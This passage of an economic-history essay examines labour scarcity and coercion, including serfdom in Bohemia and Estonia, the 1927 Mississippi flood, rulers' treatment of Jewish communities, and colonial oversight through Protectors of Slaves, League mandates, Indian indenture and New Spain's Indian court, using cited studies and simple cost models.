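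The historian Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that the Black Death had made labour scarce across Europe, yet serfdom declined in the west and later grew harsher in much of the east. He concluded that the outcome depended on the struggle between lords and peasants, not on how many peasants there were.

English landowners tried to do what Domar would have predicted. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 capped wages at pre-plague levels and punished workers who left their masters early. But lords with empty farms broke the rules to attract each other's tenants, and by 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared from England. In Russia, the law code of 1649 removed the time limit for recovering runaway serfs, and the state helped hunt them.

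Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that both sides could be right. Western Europe had many towns where a runaway could find work. The east had fewer and weaker towns, and western buyers wanted its grain, so labour scarcity there may have raised the value of forced labour more than it improved the serfs' alternatives. This interpretation of the history is plausible, but it is not a test. Serfdom may also have helped weaken eastern towns by keeping peasants from moving to them.

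Eastern Europe's earlier history suggests that scarce labour does not lead to serfdom on its own. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) cites the historian Marian Małowist, who argued that lords there made concessions to peasants in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries because people were so few. Labour was also scarce during the later, harsher serfdom, but by then lords had gained the legal power to stop peasants leaving.

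### Tests in Bohemia and the Baltic

Comparing countries cannot settle the dispute, because their laws and governments differed as well as their populations. Klein and Ogilvie's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* therefore compares 11,670 villages in 1757 Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. All the villages were under the same state and the same rules of serfdom.

Those rules made it very hard to leave. A serf needed his lord's consent to move even to another village on the same estate. The state obliged lords to return each other's runaways, and a runaway's family might suffer for his escape. Neighbours reported people who left illegally, because those who remained had to do the missing person's share of the work. Klein and colleagues argue that this makes Bohemia suitable for a test. In a free market, workers would move to where labour was scarce, but in Bohemia land per household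 stayed much the same for generations.

Villages with more land per household owed more forced labour. In the three-quarters of villages with less than 12 hectares per household, 10 per cent more land went with 2 to 3.4 per cent more labour without animals. For labour with draught animals, the increase was 5 to 10 per cent in most villages. Klein and Ogilvie think that lords especially needed animals for haulage in their mines, breweries and glassworks, and that animals had fewer other uses in towns than people did and were harder to hide.

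Bohemian lords commonly set labour duties by the size of a family's holding, and larger farms kept more animals. Part of the result may therefore reflect how lords calculated the duties rather than how scarce workers were.

In Bohemia, the size and closeness of towns made almost no difference to forced labour. Klein and Ogilvie found few statistically significant effects, and those showed slightly more forced labour near towns. Only 3 to 4 per cent of people in the Habsburg Empire, which included Bohemia, lived in towns of more than 5,000 inhabitants, and townspeople tried to suppress rural crafts that competed with their own. A serf gained little from a nearby town if its guilds did not want him and its courts would send him back.

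Force also had a limit. In villages with very few people, serfs needed most of their labour to stay alive. After the Thirty Years War, some lords temporarily excused the survivors in such villages from forced labour. This is roughly what we would expect under the care model when a protector cannot easily replace the people he protects.

Raster's *Contagious coercion* (2023) used a change in the number of workers instead of a difference between villages. Estonia suffered plagues in 1601–1606, 1657 and 1710–1712. The last killed an estimated 57 per cent of the population, but deaths varied greatly between neighbouring manors. Within a county, none of the pre-plague conditions Raster could measure predicted which manors would lose the most people.

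Written contracts between the Baltic German lords and their Estonian serfs fixed how many days a serf family worked for the lord. In 1732 the average was about 27 days of labor a week for each *Haken*, a unit of roughly six hectares. A family with a quarter of a Haken owed nearly seven days a week, which its members and any farmhands could share.

After all three plagues, manors that had lost more people demanded more days of work. A manor whose loss was one standard deviation larger demanded about 3 per cent more work than average after the first plague, 2 per cent more after the second, and 8 per cent more after the third, in 1710. The 1710 estimate rose to 20 per cent when Raster used recorded plague deaths to isolate the population loss caused by the disease, though the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about 40 per cent.

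For the two earlier plagues, Raster has only changes in population, not death counts. Serfs fleeing harsh lords would produce the same pattern, since the manors they left would have fewer people and heavier duties. Raster uses recorded deaths for 1710, which largely removes this problem. Another problem is that badly hit manors farmed less land afterwards, and a family that kept its old duties on a smaller plot would appear to owe more days per Haken. Even so, the Estonian evidence fits Domar better than it fits the idea that scarcity frees workers by itself.

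Raster attributes the increase to the serfs' lack of alternatives. Lords returned each other's runaways and controlled entry to the towns, and their language made escaped Estonian serfs easy to recognise. The description is convincing, but the paper's main results include no estimate of how much the lack of alternatives mattered.

Movement became legal when the Baltic nobility abolished serfdom in 1816 and 1819, and police registers show where people went. Migrants knew where conditions were better, and on average they moved to manors that demanded 2.28 fewer days of labour a week per Haken than their old ones. Yet living standards generally fell in the decades after abolition, even though peasants were freer to leave. Lords evicted many peasants and still charged rent in labour, and few Estonians had the money to buy land.

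### The Mississippi flood of 1927

White landowners in the American South had a weaker hold on their workers than Baltic lords, but they used some of the same methods. Anti-enticement laws made it an offence for a planter to hire another planter's workers. These laws limited competition but did not end it. Anthropologists quoted by Hornbeck and Naidu observed that when labour was scarce, landlords competed for tenants partly through their reputations for using or not using violence. The anthropologists also called threats of violence one of the basic means by which planters controlled labour.

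In Hornbeck and Naidu's simple model, a planter can pay a Black worker less than he would earn in the North by an amount equal to the cost of moving plus the value of the planter's protection against other white people. In the spring of 1927 the Mississippi broke its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles, which reduced both amounts. Families had already lost their homes, so they gave up less by moving, and what happened in the refugee camps destroyed much of their trust in the planters.

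Red Cross camps held 45 per cent of the Black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, and local planters effectively controlled the camps. Planters applied to the Red Cross for the return of "their" labour, and refugees needed passes. In May the National Guard caught and whipped 21 Black workers who had tried to escape one camp. Will Percy, whose planter family had once opposed the Ku Klux Klan to protect its workers, made Black refugees work unpaid and wear labourers' tags to get food.

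Many Black residents left anyway. Hornbeck and Naidu compared 163 cotton counties in four states, some flooded and some dry, that had been changing in similar ways before the 1927 flood. Between 1920 and 1930 the Black share of the population fell by 14 per cent in a fully flooded county relative to a dry one in the same state, and it did not recover in the next forty years. They also traced individuals from one census to the next and found that Black residents of flooded counties were 13.9 percentage points more likely to leave the county and 6.8 points more likely to leave the South. White residents were no more likely to leave than white people elsewhere.

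Landowners then replaced workers with machines. By 1940 the farm equipment in flooded counties was worth substantially more than in comparable dry ones, and the gap kept growing. Flooded counties had only about 0.04 more tractors per farm in 1940, but 0.62 more by 1970. Owners first replaced the mules that had drowned and bought the newer machines later, so repairs after the flood do not explain the change. Unflooded counties near other large southern rivers showed no similar change. It is less certain that the flood caused the differences in later decades, since much else had happened to the South by then.

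The planters do not seem to have welcomed the change. The price of their land did not jump, as it should have if losing cheap labour had pushed them into a more profitable way of farming.

The people who reached Chicago escaped a violent system. It is harder to know whether their leaving improved life for those who stayed, because there are no county wage records for the period. The planters responded first with force and later by buying machines.

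### When several rulers claimed the same people

Medieval kings and lords made agreements about Jews that resembled the laws on runaway serfs. In 1198 Philip II of France and the count of Champagne promised not to keep each other's Jews. An ordinance of 1230 extended the rule to other lords and allowed a lord to seize his Jew anywhere in the kingdom, as he would his own serf. A lender who fled a heavy tax in one lordship could no longer count on being allowed to settle in another.

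In the Holy Roman Empire, rulers were less able to cooperate. Emperors claimed all Jews as "serfs of the chamber" who owed them taxes, but over time they pawned or gave away many of these rights. A bishop, a town council and the emperor might all draw income from the same Jewish lenders.

In *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms*, Finley and Koyama (2018) found that violence against Jewish communities in the Holy Roman Empire during the Black Death was worse in places governed by archbishops, bishops or free cities than in those governed by the emperor or secular princes. They attribute this to competition for the income from Jewish moneylending, which left communities vulnerable in a crisis.

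Shared claims are dangerous because they can reverse the inequality under which a ruler keeps his promise. In the earlier example, the dependents brought their protector 4 a year, so the relation was worth 40 to him and he left alone their property, which was worth 30. If a rival takes half the yearly income, the relation is worth only 20 to each ruler, but whoever seizes the property first still gets the full 30. Each ruler also has to fear that the other will seize it first.

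Charles IV, the king at the time, behaved much as this reasoning suggests. He had been fighting rivals for the throne and needed to reward supporters and buy off opponents. In June 1349 he pawned the Jews of Frankfurt to the city for 15,200 pounds of hellers and agreed not to hold the city responsible if anyone killed them. A mob killed them the following month. He also promised the margrave of Brandenburg, a former opponent, his choice of three Jewish houses in Nuremberg after the next massacre there, which took place in December.

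These documents support the explanation more directly than the statistics do. The type of ruler is only a rough measure of how many people claimed the right to tax a community. Bishops' seats and free cities were often large trading towns with powerful guilds, and many lay along the Rhine, where the rumour of poisoned wells spread. Any of these differences could have made pogroms worse there, and comparing rulers can only partly separate their effects.

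Contested authority did not make a massacre inevitable. In Regensburg, the emperor, the bishop, the dukes of Bavaria and the council all had interests in the city's Jews, but in 1349 more than 200 leading citizens swore to defend the Jews, who survived. The council expelled their descendants in February 1519, a month after the death of Emperor Maximilian, who had resisted the expulsion, and before the princes could elect his successor.

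### Rulers who invited Jews to settle

Other rulers gained by taking in people whom their neighbours had driven out. Count Palatine Ruprecht I sheltered survivors from Worms and Speyer in Heidelberg in 1349. After Spain expelled its Jews in 1492, Sultan Bayezid II admitted many of them to the Ottoman Empire, where Jewish weavers in Salonica later supplied cloth for the sultan's infantry. In 1671, a year after Emperor Leopold I expelled the Jews of Vienna, the elector of Brandenburg invited fifty of the families to settle in his lands, but only rich ones.

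Tuscany is the clearest comparison, because one ruler treated two groups of Jews differently at the same time. Grand Duke Ferdinando I wanted merchants for his new port at Livorno, and in 1591 and 1593 he issued charters to attract them, above all Jews of Spanish and Portuguese descent. He offered them protection from the Inquisition, relief from old debts and the right to own houses, and he did not confine them to a ghetto. These merchants could have gone to Venice or Salonica instead. The Jews of Florence and Siena, who were already his subjects and had fewer alternatives, remained in the ghettos his father had created.

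Livorno's merchants were also richer and had better trading connections, so the effect of their usefulness is hard to separate from the effect of their ability to leave. But the charters contain the kind of promises a ruler makes to people who have not yet arrived.

Rivalry between rulers seems to have improved protection when they had to attract people, the winner could expect to keep the income, and the people could leave again with their wealth. It encouraged seizure when several rulers had claims on people who were already settled and could not easily leave, especially if war or a disputed succession made each ruler doubt that his claim would last. Rulers competed for income from Jews both in Frankfurt in 1349, where they bargained with each other, and in Livorno in the 1590s, where the grand duke had to bargain with the merchants.

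Poland's private towns fit this account fairly well. In 1539 King Sigismund I gave nobles sole authority over the Jews who lived on their estates. Nobles competed for Jewish traders and leaseholders, and by the mid-eighteenth century more than half of the country's Jews lived on nobles' estates. A noble could still throw a leaseholder into a dungeon for falling behind with the rent. The work that earned Jews the nobles' protection also made them enemies. In the uprising of 1648, Cossacks and peasants killed thousands of Jews, partly because they saw them as the nobles' agents, and the nobles could not stop them.

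A ruler's invitation was reliable only while he had an interest in keeping it. Ruprecht I's nephew and successor expelled the Jews from the Palatinate in 1390 and gave their houses and books to the university at Heidelberg. In 1556 the duke of Urbino welcomed refugees to Pesaro after papal officials burned about two dozen converts at Ancona, a rival port down the coast. He hoped to gain Ancona's trade, and Jewish merchants in the Ottoman Empire tried to divert it to Pesaro by boycotting Ancona. But Pesaro had a poor harbour, and Jews still living in Ancona feared that a boycott would bring reprisals on them. The boycott collapsed, and in 1558 the duke ordered the refugees to leave.

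King Manuel I of Portugal tried to keep the country's Jews by preventing them from leaving. Tens of thousands had crossed from Spain in 1492. Manuel agreed to expel the Jews as a condition of marrying a Spanish princess, but he did not want to lose their skills and money. In 1497 he restricted the ports from which they could sail, took children from their parents, and had thousands of people baptised by force. Two years later he forbade the converts to leave without his permission. In 1506 a mob in Lisbon killed perhaps 2,000 of them, and the following year Manuel let the converts leave.

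## Oversight by an outside power

Dependents who cannot leave their protector may still be able to complain to someone above him. A slave owner in a British colony answered to the government in London, and after the First World War some colonial rulers answered to the League of Nations. Such oversight helps only if the overseer learns of abuse, judges it fairly, has the power to punish it and wants to. The Congo Free State, which Leopold II of Belgium founded on humanitarian promises, had no effective overseer.

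A protector who thinks of breaking the rules can work out roughly what it will cost him. If l is the chance that the overseer learns of the abuse, j the chance that he then finds against the protector, p the chance that he imposes a penalty and F its size, the expected cost is

l × j × p × F.

Suppose slaves report one unlawful flogging in five, and an official believes three reports in ten and fines the manager 900 guilders each time. Each unlawful flogging then costs a manager 54 guilders on average. Doubling the fine would raise this to 108, but no fine would deter managers if the official never believed the slaves' reports.

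Oversight depends at every stage on whether the overseer wants to act. An official who does not want to can avoid visiting, disbelieve the witnesses or impose the smallest fine, and this unwillingness can easily look like ignorance or caution.

### The Protectors of Slaves

In the 1820s the British government tried to make slavery milder without abolishing it. Its power was greatest in the crown colonies, which had no elected assemblies of planters to obstruct it. In March 1824 Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, printed a draft order for Trinidad that created a separate Protector of Slaves. Until then, an officer of the Port of Spain town council had acted as guardian of slaves. Berbice and Demerara, two neighbouring colonies in what is now Guyana, had Protectors by the end of 1826. A later order, printed in Hansard's *Condition of the Slaves in the West*, required a Protector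 in each of six crown colonies. Jamaica's planter-controlled assembly refused to create an independent office of this kind.

Demerara's first Protector, A. W. Young, held the post for five years. He was an army officer, not a planter, but colonists liked him. Island Lives (2023) records that a deputation of Trinidad's inhabitants had offered him a piece of plate worth 250 sovereigns when his regiment disbanded in 1825.

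*An Ordinance for Promoting the Religious Instruction and Bettering the State*, by the Council of Government of Berbice (1826), barred the Protector from owning or managing a plantation or having any stake in plantation slaves. His assistants were the magistrates of each district. The ordinance assumed that some of them would be planters, and it required any magistrate who managed an estate to send in his own punishment records along with his neighbours'.

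London learned of abuse mainly through these records. Managers had to record every punishment within 48 hours and swear twice a year that their books were accurate. The Protector reported to London every six months and received no salary until he had sworn to his report. Burnard, in *Hearing Slaves Speak*, a collection of slaves' complaints from Berbice, counts nearly 7,000 punishments in six months among about 20,000 slaves. A quarter of the punishments were whippings.

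The penalties gave managers little reason to be honest. The fine for flogging a woman was 1,400 guilders, while the fine for falsifying the book was only 300. A manager who recorded such a flogging faced a fine of 1,400, and one who hid it faced 1,700 if exposed. Hiding it was cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure was above about 82 per cent, leaving aside his conscience and any separate charge of perjury. This makes it hard to interpret the reports of John Ross, a manager of 440 slaves, who recorded 137 punishments in one four-month period and 13 in the next. He may have become milder or merely recorded fewer of the punishments he gave.

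#### How officials heard complaints

Slaves in Berbice could also complain to the Fiscal, the colony's chief legal officer, whose post the British had inherited from the Dutch. He was the colony's highest-paid official, and Burnard points out that he had a financial interest in hearing complaints because he fined every owner whom a slave brought before him, whatever the outcome. The ordinance of 1826 also gave him half the fines imposed under it. But he mixed socially with the leading planters and believed that discipline would collapse if he did not support their authority.

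Most complaints failed. AAIHS's *Surviving Slavery*, a review of a book by the historian Randy Browne, reports that 70 per cent of complaints to the Fiscal failed and that most owners seem to have escaped punishment even when they had broken the law. No similar count exists for the Protectors, but they too overwhelmingly sided with owners and managers, according to Akinkunmi (2022) in *‘They were laid down and flogged, their coats are stained with blood’*.

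In October 1829 Jacoba and four other women told Young that their manager, a Mr Rush, made them carry crushed cane from three in the morning until nine at night. When they cut cane instead, he had put them in the stocks and then in solitary confinement, day after day. Young fined Rush 1,000 guilders, the lowest penalty available, for inflicting two punishments on the same day, but did not penalise him for the eighteen-hour days. In Berbice, the Protector David Power helped a seamstress named Christina, who objected to being sent into the fields, but he did so because her father was European and the colony usually spared such women field work.

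The rules of evidence made it harder to judge the worst cases. A slave could testify only if a clergyman had certified that he or she understood an oath. Even certified slaves could not testify against a free person on a capital charge, unless the court used an older power to admit them. A manager who killed a slave therefore had less to fear from slave witnesses than one who gave more lashes than the law allowed.

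Complainants who lost usually received a reprimand, and the Fiscal had some punished. They then went back to the manager they had accused. Telemachus and Caroline told the Fiscal that a manager had raped their young daughter Elizabeth, who had since died. After a long investigation he dismissed the case, and they had to return to the plantation. The Fiscal disapproved of managers who took revenge on complainants, but he was seldom there to see it. The Protector could be dangerous to approach as well. In November 1828 a manager brought three women before him for insubordination, and the Protector ordered them into solitary confinement until the following Monday and again over the holidays.

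The government in London received a great deal of information and could impose its rules on these colonies, so oversight failed mostly when officials judged complaints. These officials lived among planters and shared many of their assumptions. The government's own will to protect slaves was also limited, because it wanted them to keep working and owners to keep their property. Burnard notes that mortality in Berbice was high and that the slave population did not reproduce itself.

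### Reports to Geneva

After the First World War the victors took over Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces, but agreed to rule them as mandates under the League of Nations. The Permanent Mandates Commission, a group of about ten experts, first met in Geneva in 1921. It read an annual report from each ruling government and questioned an official the government sent. Most members came from countries that held no mandates, though several had been colonial governors. Unlike the Protectors, the members did not live among settlers, but they also had less contact with the people they were supposed to protect.

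The Commission could not inspect a territory. Inhabitants had to send their petitions through the government they were complaining about, which added its own comments. When the Commission asked in 1926 whether it might sometimes hear petitioners in person, the ruling powers objected and the League's Council refused. The Commission also could not impose sanctions. It could only advise the Council, on which Britain and France had permanent seats.

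The case of the Bondelswarts, a small herding people in South West Africa (now Namibia), showed how little outside oversight could achieve. South Africa governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate, and its administration had sharply raised the tax on dogs. The Bondelswarts hunted with dogs, and settlers who wanted farm workers complained that hunting let the Bondelswarts live without working for wages. In 1922 the Bondelswarts also refused to hand over Abraham Morris, a leader who had returned from exile with armed followers. The administrator, Gijsbert Hofmeyr, led several hundred men against them and had two aeroplanes bomb their camp. About a hundred Bondelswarts died, including women and children.

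The Commission did learn of the killings. Dantès Bellegarde, Haiti's delegate to the League, raised them in the Assembly that September, and South Africa had to explain itself. But the Commission had to rely on South Africa's own inquiry and an official from the administration, and any testimony from the Bondelswarts reached it at second hand. Most of its members still criticised the policies that had led to the conflict, but they could not produce a unanimous report. The Council noted their findings and hoped for improvement, and Hofmeyr remained administrator until 1926.

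Oversight failed here mainly because the League could not punish South Africa, but its leading members also had little wish to. In the same years, Britain was bombing villages in Iraq, its own mandate, and a strict rule against such methods would have applied to Britain too.

In Samoa, which New Zealand governed, the Commission itself seems to have been unwilling to intervene. In the late 1920s the Mau movement organised a peaceful boycott of the administration. One of its leaders, Olaf Nelson, travelled to Geneva in 1928 to support a petition with nearly 8,000 signatures, representing most of the territory's adult men. The Commission refused to hear him and sided with New Zealand. Members who had governed colonies themselves saw an unruly population as a sign of weak government. In December 1929 police in Apia fired on a Mau procession and killed at least eight people, including a high chief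 who was calling for peace.

The historian Susan Pedersen, in *The Guardians* (2015), concludes that mandated territories were not generally better governed than ordinary colonies. She finds that the system mattered mainly because it forced the ruling powers to defend their conduct publicly, in a common language of trusteeship. It also made outright annexation harder. Germany, which joined the League in 1926, had a particular interest in preventing annexation because it hoped to recover its colonies. Rivalry between states thus made the League somewhat more willing to act, though this protected the territories' legal status more than the people in them.

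### Visiting missions

The United Nations replaced the Commission with the Trusteeship Council, which first met in 1947. The Council heard petitioners in person and regularly sent missions to the territories, neither of which the Commission could do, though the governments that ran the territories had to agree to the timing of the missions. Its members were governments rather than experts, and only half of them administered trust territories, so the ruling powers no longer dealt mainly with retired colonial officials who thought as they did.

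Better information about abuses did not give outside overseers the power to reverse them. In 1951 Britain evicted about 3,000 Meru people from their land in Tanganyika, the mainland of present-day Tanzania, to make room for European ranchers. The next year Kirilo Japhet, a Meru spokesman, went to New York and told the Trusteeship Council about the burned houses and lost cattle. The Council expressed regret. A stronger resolution urging Britain to return the land fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the General Assembly, and the Meru did not get their land back at the time.

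South Africa avoided even this much scrutiny by refusing to place South West Africa under the new council. The League had supervised the territory for two decades, but the United Nations could not make South Africa, the most notorious of the mandatory governments, submit to the stricter system.

### Control over the supply of workers

The government of British India had a sanction that the League lacked. It could stop the ships that carried indentured workers to the colonies, where planters depended on new arrivals. After Britain abolished slavery, planters in Mauritius, the Caribbean, Natal and later Fiji recruited more than a million Indians, usually on five-year contracts. These workers could go to prison for missing work.

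The British Empire reused much of the older system of protection. Burnard (2018), in *A voice for slaves*, places the Fiscal of Berbice at the beginning of "protection" as an imperial practice. Later, Indian ports and many of the colonies that received Indian workers had officials called Protectors. Their early record was mixed. An official paper in the Public Record Office, on the first Indians in British Guiana, admits that some grievances went unredressed for several months. Once the governor knew of them, the manager and doctor of one estate lost their posts. The writer thought that reports on the workers' condition should have been more frequent.

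India had suspended emigration in 1838, after abolitionists in Britain and critics in Calcutta protested that recruiters were deceiving and kidnapping people. It reopened the route to Mauritius in 1842 and to the Caribbean in 1844, with closer regulation at the ports. The planters accepted these rules because they wanted the workers.

Natal offers a clearer test. Ships had stopped bringing Indians there in 1866 because of a depression. When the first workers returned to India in 1871, they complained of floggings and unpaid wages, and the Indian government would not let recruitment resume until Natal had dealt with the complaints. By then Natal's sugar planters were short of labour again. The colony held an inquiry in 1872 and appointed a Protector of Indian Immigrants, and the ships returned in 1874. The planters and their crop were the same as before, but the Indian government now had testimony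 from workers whom their employers could no longer intimidate, and it could withhold labour the planters needed.

The sanction was weaker after recruitment resumed, because India could then punish a single bad employer only by stopping the whole trade, which it was reluctant to do. A Natal law of 1891 let courts fine or imprison workers who left an estate in a large group to complain to the Protector, even if their complaint was justified. The colony paid the Protector's salary, and India had no inspector of its own on the estates.

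A ban also did not directly help people already overseas. India stopped emigration to the French island of Réunion in 1882 because of persistent ill-treatment, when thousands of Indians still lived there. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer who values each worker more uses more force if the worker's alternatives stay the same, so cutting off new arrivals could make life harder for those who remained. The threat of a ban was also weaker where planters could recruit elsewhere. Suriname, a Dutch colony, recruited heavily from Java as well as India.

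#### Where the will came from

For most of the nineteenth century, the Indian government stopped emigration only when abuse became notorious. It was a British administration under pressure from London to help the colonies, and many of its officials believed emigration gave poor Indians a chance to earn more. This belief had some basis, since some emigrants did save money or acquire land.

Indian opinion had more influence on indenture policy after 1900. Indian members of the viceroy's legislative council could draw attention to their case, although the government could still outvote them. In 1910 Gopal Krishna Gokhale, a leading nationalist, persuaded the council to support ending recruitment for Natal, where Indians faced a special tax and many other restrictions. Recruitment ended in July 1911. In 1912 Gokhale proposed abolishing indenture everywhere, but the official majority defeated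 the proposal by 33 votes to 22.

The campaign grew over the next four years. In 1913 an Indian newspaper published the story of Kunti, a worker in Fiji who had jumped into a river to escape an overseer. The clergyman C. F. Andrews and his colleague W. W. Pearson went to Fiji in 1915 and described the violence, suicides and sexual exploitation on its plantations. Women's groups petitioned the viceroy, Lord Hardinge. He agreed to abolition in principle in March 1916, and the government halted recruitment a year later. Fiji cancelled its remaining contracts at the start of 1920.

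Officials had known about many of these abuses for decades, so new information alone does not explain the change. Public opinion explains it better, because ordinary Indians could not vote the government out but could make the country harder to govern. The war makes it hard to tell how much difference public opinion made by itself. In 1916 Britain needed India's loyalty, ships were scarce, and the army was recruiting some of the same young men the colonies wanted, so Hardinge might have moved more slowly in peacetime.

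### Can publicity do the work of punishment?

An overseer who only collects reports and asks awkward questions can still embarrass a protector or alert someone with the power to act. Defenders of weak oversight can argue that it was meant to work this way rather than through fines and bans.

Evidence from Berbice partly supports this. Most plantation owners lived abroad and left their estates to managers. Burnard finds that 73 per cent of several thousand complaints concerned 20 managers, and that complaints occasionally led to a manager's removal even when the Fiscal found against the slave. Absent owners had a selfish reason to listen, since a manager whom slaves would not obey was bad for the crop. Parliament also printed officials' reports from the colonies, and abolitionists searched such papers for evidence. In March 1829 the Anti-Slavery Monthly Reporter carried an item headed "Fresh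 Atrocities in Berbice". Such stories helped to discredit slavery in the years before Parliament abolished it in 1833, although a huge slave revolt in Jamaica and the reform of Parliament probably did more to hasten the decision.

Protectors can respond to publicity by changing the form of the abuse. After abolitionists made the flogging of women a scandal, Berbice banned it from November 1826, but the same ordinance authorised stocks, handcuffs and up to three days of solitary confinement instead. Akinkunmi describes how managers in Berbice and Demerara came to rely on these punishments. A count of floggings would have shown an improvement while the abuse continued in these other forms. In 1829 Lydia, who had given birth two months earlier, complained that her manager had locked her up every night for three weeks because she could not finish her weeding. She could not reach her child, and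 the milk soured in her breasts.

Publicity may have saved lives in South West Africa. In 1925 the Rehoboth Basters, a community of mixed descent, defied the South African administration over their right to govern themselves. With aircraft overhead, troops surrounded their town and arrested several hundred people without killing anyone. Officials had good reason to avoid another scandal like the one over the killing of Bondelswarts. But the Basters surrendered, whereas some of the Bondelswarts had fought, so the Basters' restraint may have mattered as much as the League of Nations' attention.

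Bad publicity did less to restrain France. In October 1925 its army shelled Damascus for two days to suppress a revolt, and newspapers around the world described the ruins. The Mandates Commission held a special session on Syria early in 1926 and criticised some French actions, but upheld France's authority. That May the French shelled another quarter of Damascus. France had decided that keeping Syria was worth the bad publicity, and nobody with the power to stop it objected strongly enough to do so.

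Publicity may work better over decades than during a crisis. Pedersen argues that years of public questioning made permanent rule over other peoples harder to justify. If this hastened self-government, trust territories should have become independent well before neighbouring colonies that faced less international scrutiny. In East Africa the difference was small. Tanganyika, a trust territory that received UN visiting missions and sent petitions to New York, became independent in 1961, Uganda in 1962 and Kenya in 1963.

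## The right to go to court

A person with legal standing can start a case in his own name, and a judge has to decide it. When Kirilo Japhet told the Trusteeship Council about his people's burned houses, he had no way to make it decide anything. The right to go to court matters most where officials would rather not know about an abuse. Slaves in Berbice could complain to a Protector, but if he sided with the manager, they could not pursue a case themselves.

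### When the threat of a lawsuit deters

Suppose a protector would gain B from an abuse. Let s be the chance that the victim brings a claim, w the chance that she wins it and somebody enforces the judgment, and F the penalty. If he cares only about his own gain, the threat of a lawsuit deters him when

s × w × F > B.

In an invented example, the abuse would gain him 100, the penalty is 300, and half of all victims sue. If w is 0.8, he expects to lose 0.5 × 0.8 × 300, or 120, and leaves them alone. If w is 0.4, he expects to lose 60 and goes ahead.

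Even with fair judges, w can be 0.4 if they find for the victim eight times in ten but officials carry out only half of their orders. Victims are likely to notice the unenforced orders, and some will stop suing. If half of those who would have sued give up, the expected loss falls from 60 to 30.

Courts often order a wrongdoer only to give back what he took. F then equals B, so the expected loss is smaller than the gain unless the victim is certain both to sue and to win. A landowner who has a one-in-three chance of having to return a stolen field still gains, on average, by stealing it.

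### The General Indian Court of New Spain

From 1592 until about 1820, Indigenous people in New Spain, the Spanish colony centred on Mexico, could take their claims to a special court in Mexico City. The viceroy, who governed for the king, presided over it. *The Everyday Materials of Colonial Legal Spaces*, by Premo, Ramnath and colleagues, reports that Indigenous men each paid half a real (about a sixteenth of a peso) a year to support the court. The historian Woodrow Borah called the system "justice by insurance" because villages that stayed out of court shared the costs of those that went.

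Carrillo, reviewing Woodrow Borah's *Justice by Insurance*, reports that cases in this court were cheaper, shorter and simpler than those of Spanish settlers. Villagers still had to bring witnesses, some from two weeks' journey away, and minor court officers demanded illegal fees.

Borah counted the cases that Indigenous claimants brought in August and September 1784. Of these, 43 per cent concerned property. Another 38 per cent named Spanish defendants in matters other than land, mostly local officials accused of neglecting their duties or abusing their power. The remaining 19 per cent were disputes among Indigenous people. This is a small sample from a court that lasted more than two centuries, but it shows that villagers sued the people who governed them.

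#### What claimants won

Nobody knows how often villagers won. Borah gives no figure, because many records omit the outcome and the losing side could appeal to a higher court. Claimants also dropped many suits. Some probably ran out of money, while others may have settled privately, which would count as a success for the court.

Franco Vivanco (2018), in a draft of *Justice as Checks and Balances*, analysed archivists' summaries of some 30,000 of the court's documents and found language about protection in 18 per cent of them. This figure does not measure how often villages succeeded, since a village could win a protective order and lose it later. In 1691 the people of Tesayuca complained that a Spanish farmer had taken land called Tetitlan. The viceroy and judges at first protected the village's possession. The villagers produced an order from 1552 supporting their claim, but the farmer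 said it referred to a different place, Etetitlan. Tesayuca lost after four years of litigation.

Other claimants did better, even against powerful men. In 1680 a gang burned the houses of villagers who were resettling an abandoned town in the province of Metepec. The court traced the attack to the Count of Santiago, and the viceroy granted the villagers the land and sent an officer to restore it to them. Franco Vivanco could not establish whether the count obeyed, but the town still had 414 Indigenous inhabitants in 1800. In 1785 the court fined a magistrate in Tlapan nearly 8,000 pesos after textile workers accused him of keeping their wages, which he said he was holding because they would have spent the money on drink.

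#### Why the crown let villagers sue its colonists

The Spanish crown depended partly on Indigenous people's tribute and labour, and most of those people had died. Borah and two colleagues estimated that the population of central Mexico fell from about 25 million in 1519 to about 1 million in 1605. Other scholars start from a much lower initial population but agree that the collapse was catastrophic. The crown expected to collect tribute for generations, so it had a more encompassing stake, in McGuire and Olson's terms, than a settler who could exhaust a village and go home rich.

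The crown also did not want colonists to gather enough land and workers to become an aristocracy it could not control. Lawsuits helped because villagers told the viceroy what his own officials were doing and paid for the court that heard them. Franco Vivanco formalizes this in a model where the crown protects villagers when their numbers are low and the local elite is growing too strong. *Justice as Checks and Balances* (2021), the published version, likewise predicts rulings more favourable to villagers in cases that threatened to increase the elite's power.

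The Metepec and Tesayuca cases fit the model. The Metepec villagers had recently suffered an epidemic and faced a count with hired thugs, while the Tesayuca villagers faced only a farmer. But with thousands of cases available, a researcher can find a pair to fit almost any theory. The court's later history is also consistent with the model. The Indigenous population recovered in the eighteenth century, but the number of documents from the court did not grow with it and eventually fell. There were 137 village riots and uprisings between 1700 and 1819. The crown may have had less reason to protect people who were no longer scarce, though land had also become scarcer, which gave villagers and landowners more to fight over.

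Even a willing crown depended on local magistrates to carry out its justice. In 1798 the authorities of a Mixe village in Oaxaca complained that their Zapotec neighbours had burned their crops. Their magistrate forwarded the complaint to the magistrate of the neighbouring district, who tore it up, as Premo and colleagues relate.

When Mexico became independent in 1821, villagers became equal citizens in law and lost their separate court. In 1856 a new law ordered villages to break up much of the land they held in common. By then the national government answered largely to landowners, so losing the court was only one of several reasons villages became easier to dispossess.

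### Buying freedom by instalments in Cuba

Slaves in Spanish Cuba could buy their freedom in instalments, a practice called *coartación*. Slave and owner agreed on a price, and after the first payment a later owner could not raise it. Alejandro de la Fuente's *Slave Law and Claims-Making in Cuba* (2011) describes a seventeen-year-old named Juan who was sold four times in 1690, each time on condition that he would go free when he paid the remaining 200 pesos. A woman who had paid half her price was entitled to half her own labour.

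Slaves' right to buy their freedom in instalments, called coartación, came from custom. Lucena Salmoral (1999), in *El derecho de coartación del esclavo en la América española*, first finds it in royal law in 1768 and believes it arose in the eighteenth century, but de la Fuente found a Cuban case from 1597. A regulation of 1842 finally obliged owners to accept a first payment of at least 50 pesos. If slave and owner could not agree on a price, each side had an assessor, and a third assessor decided between them.

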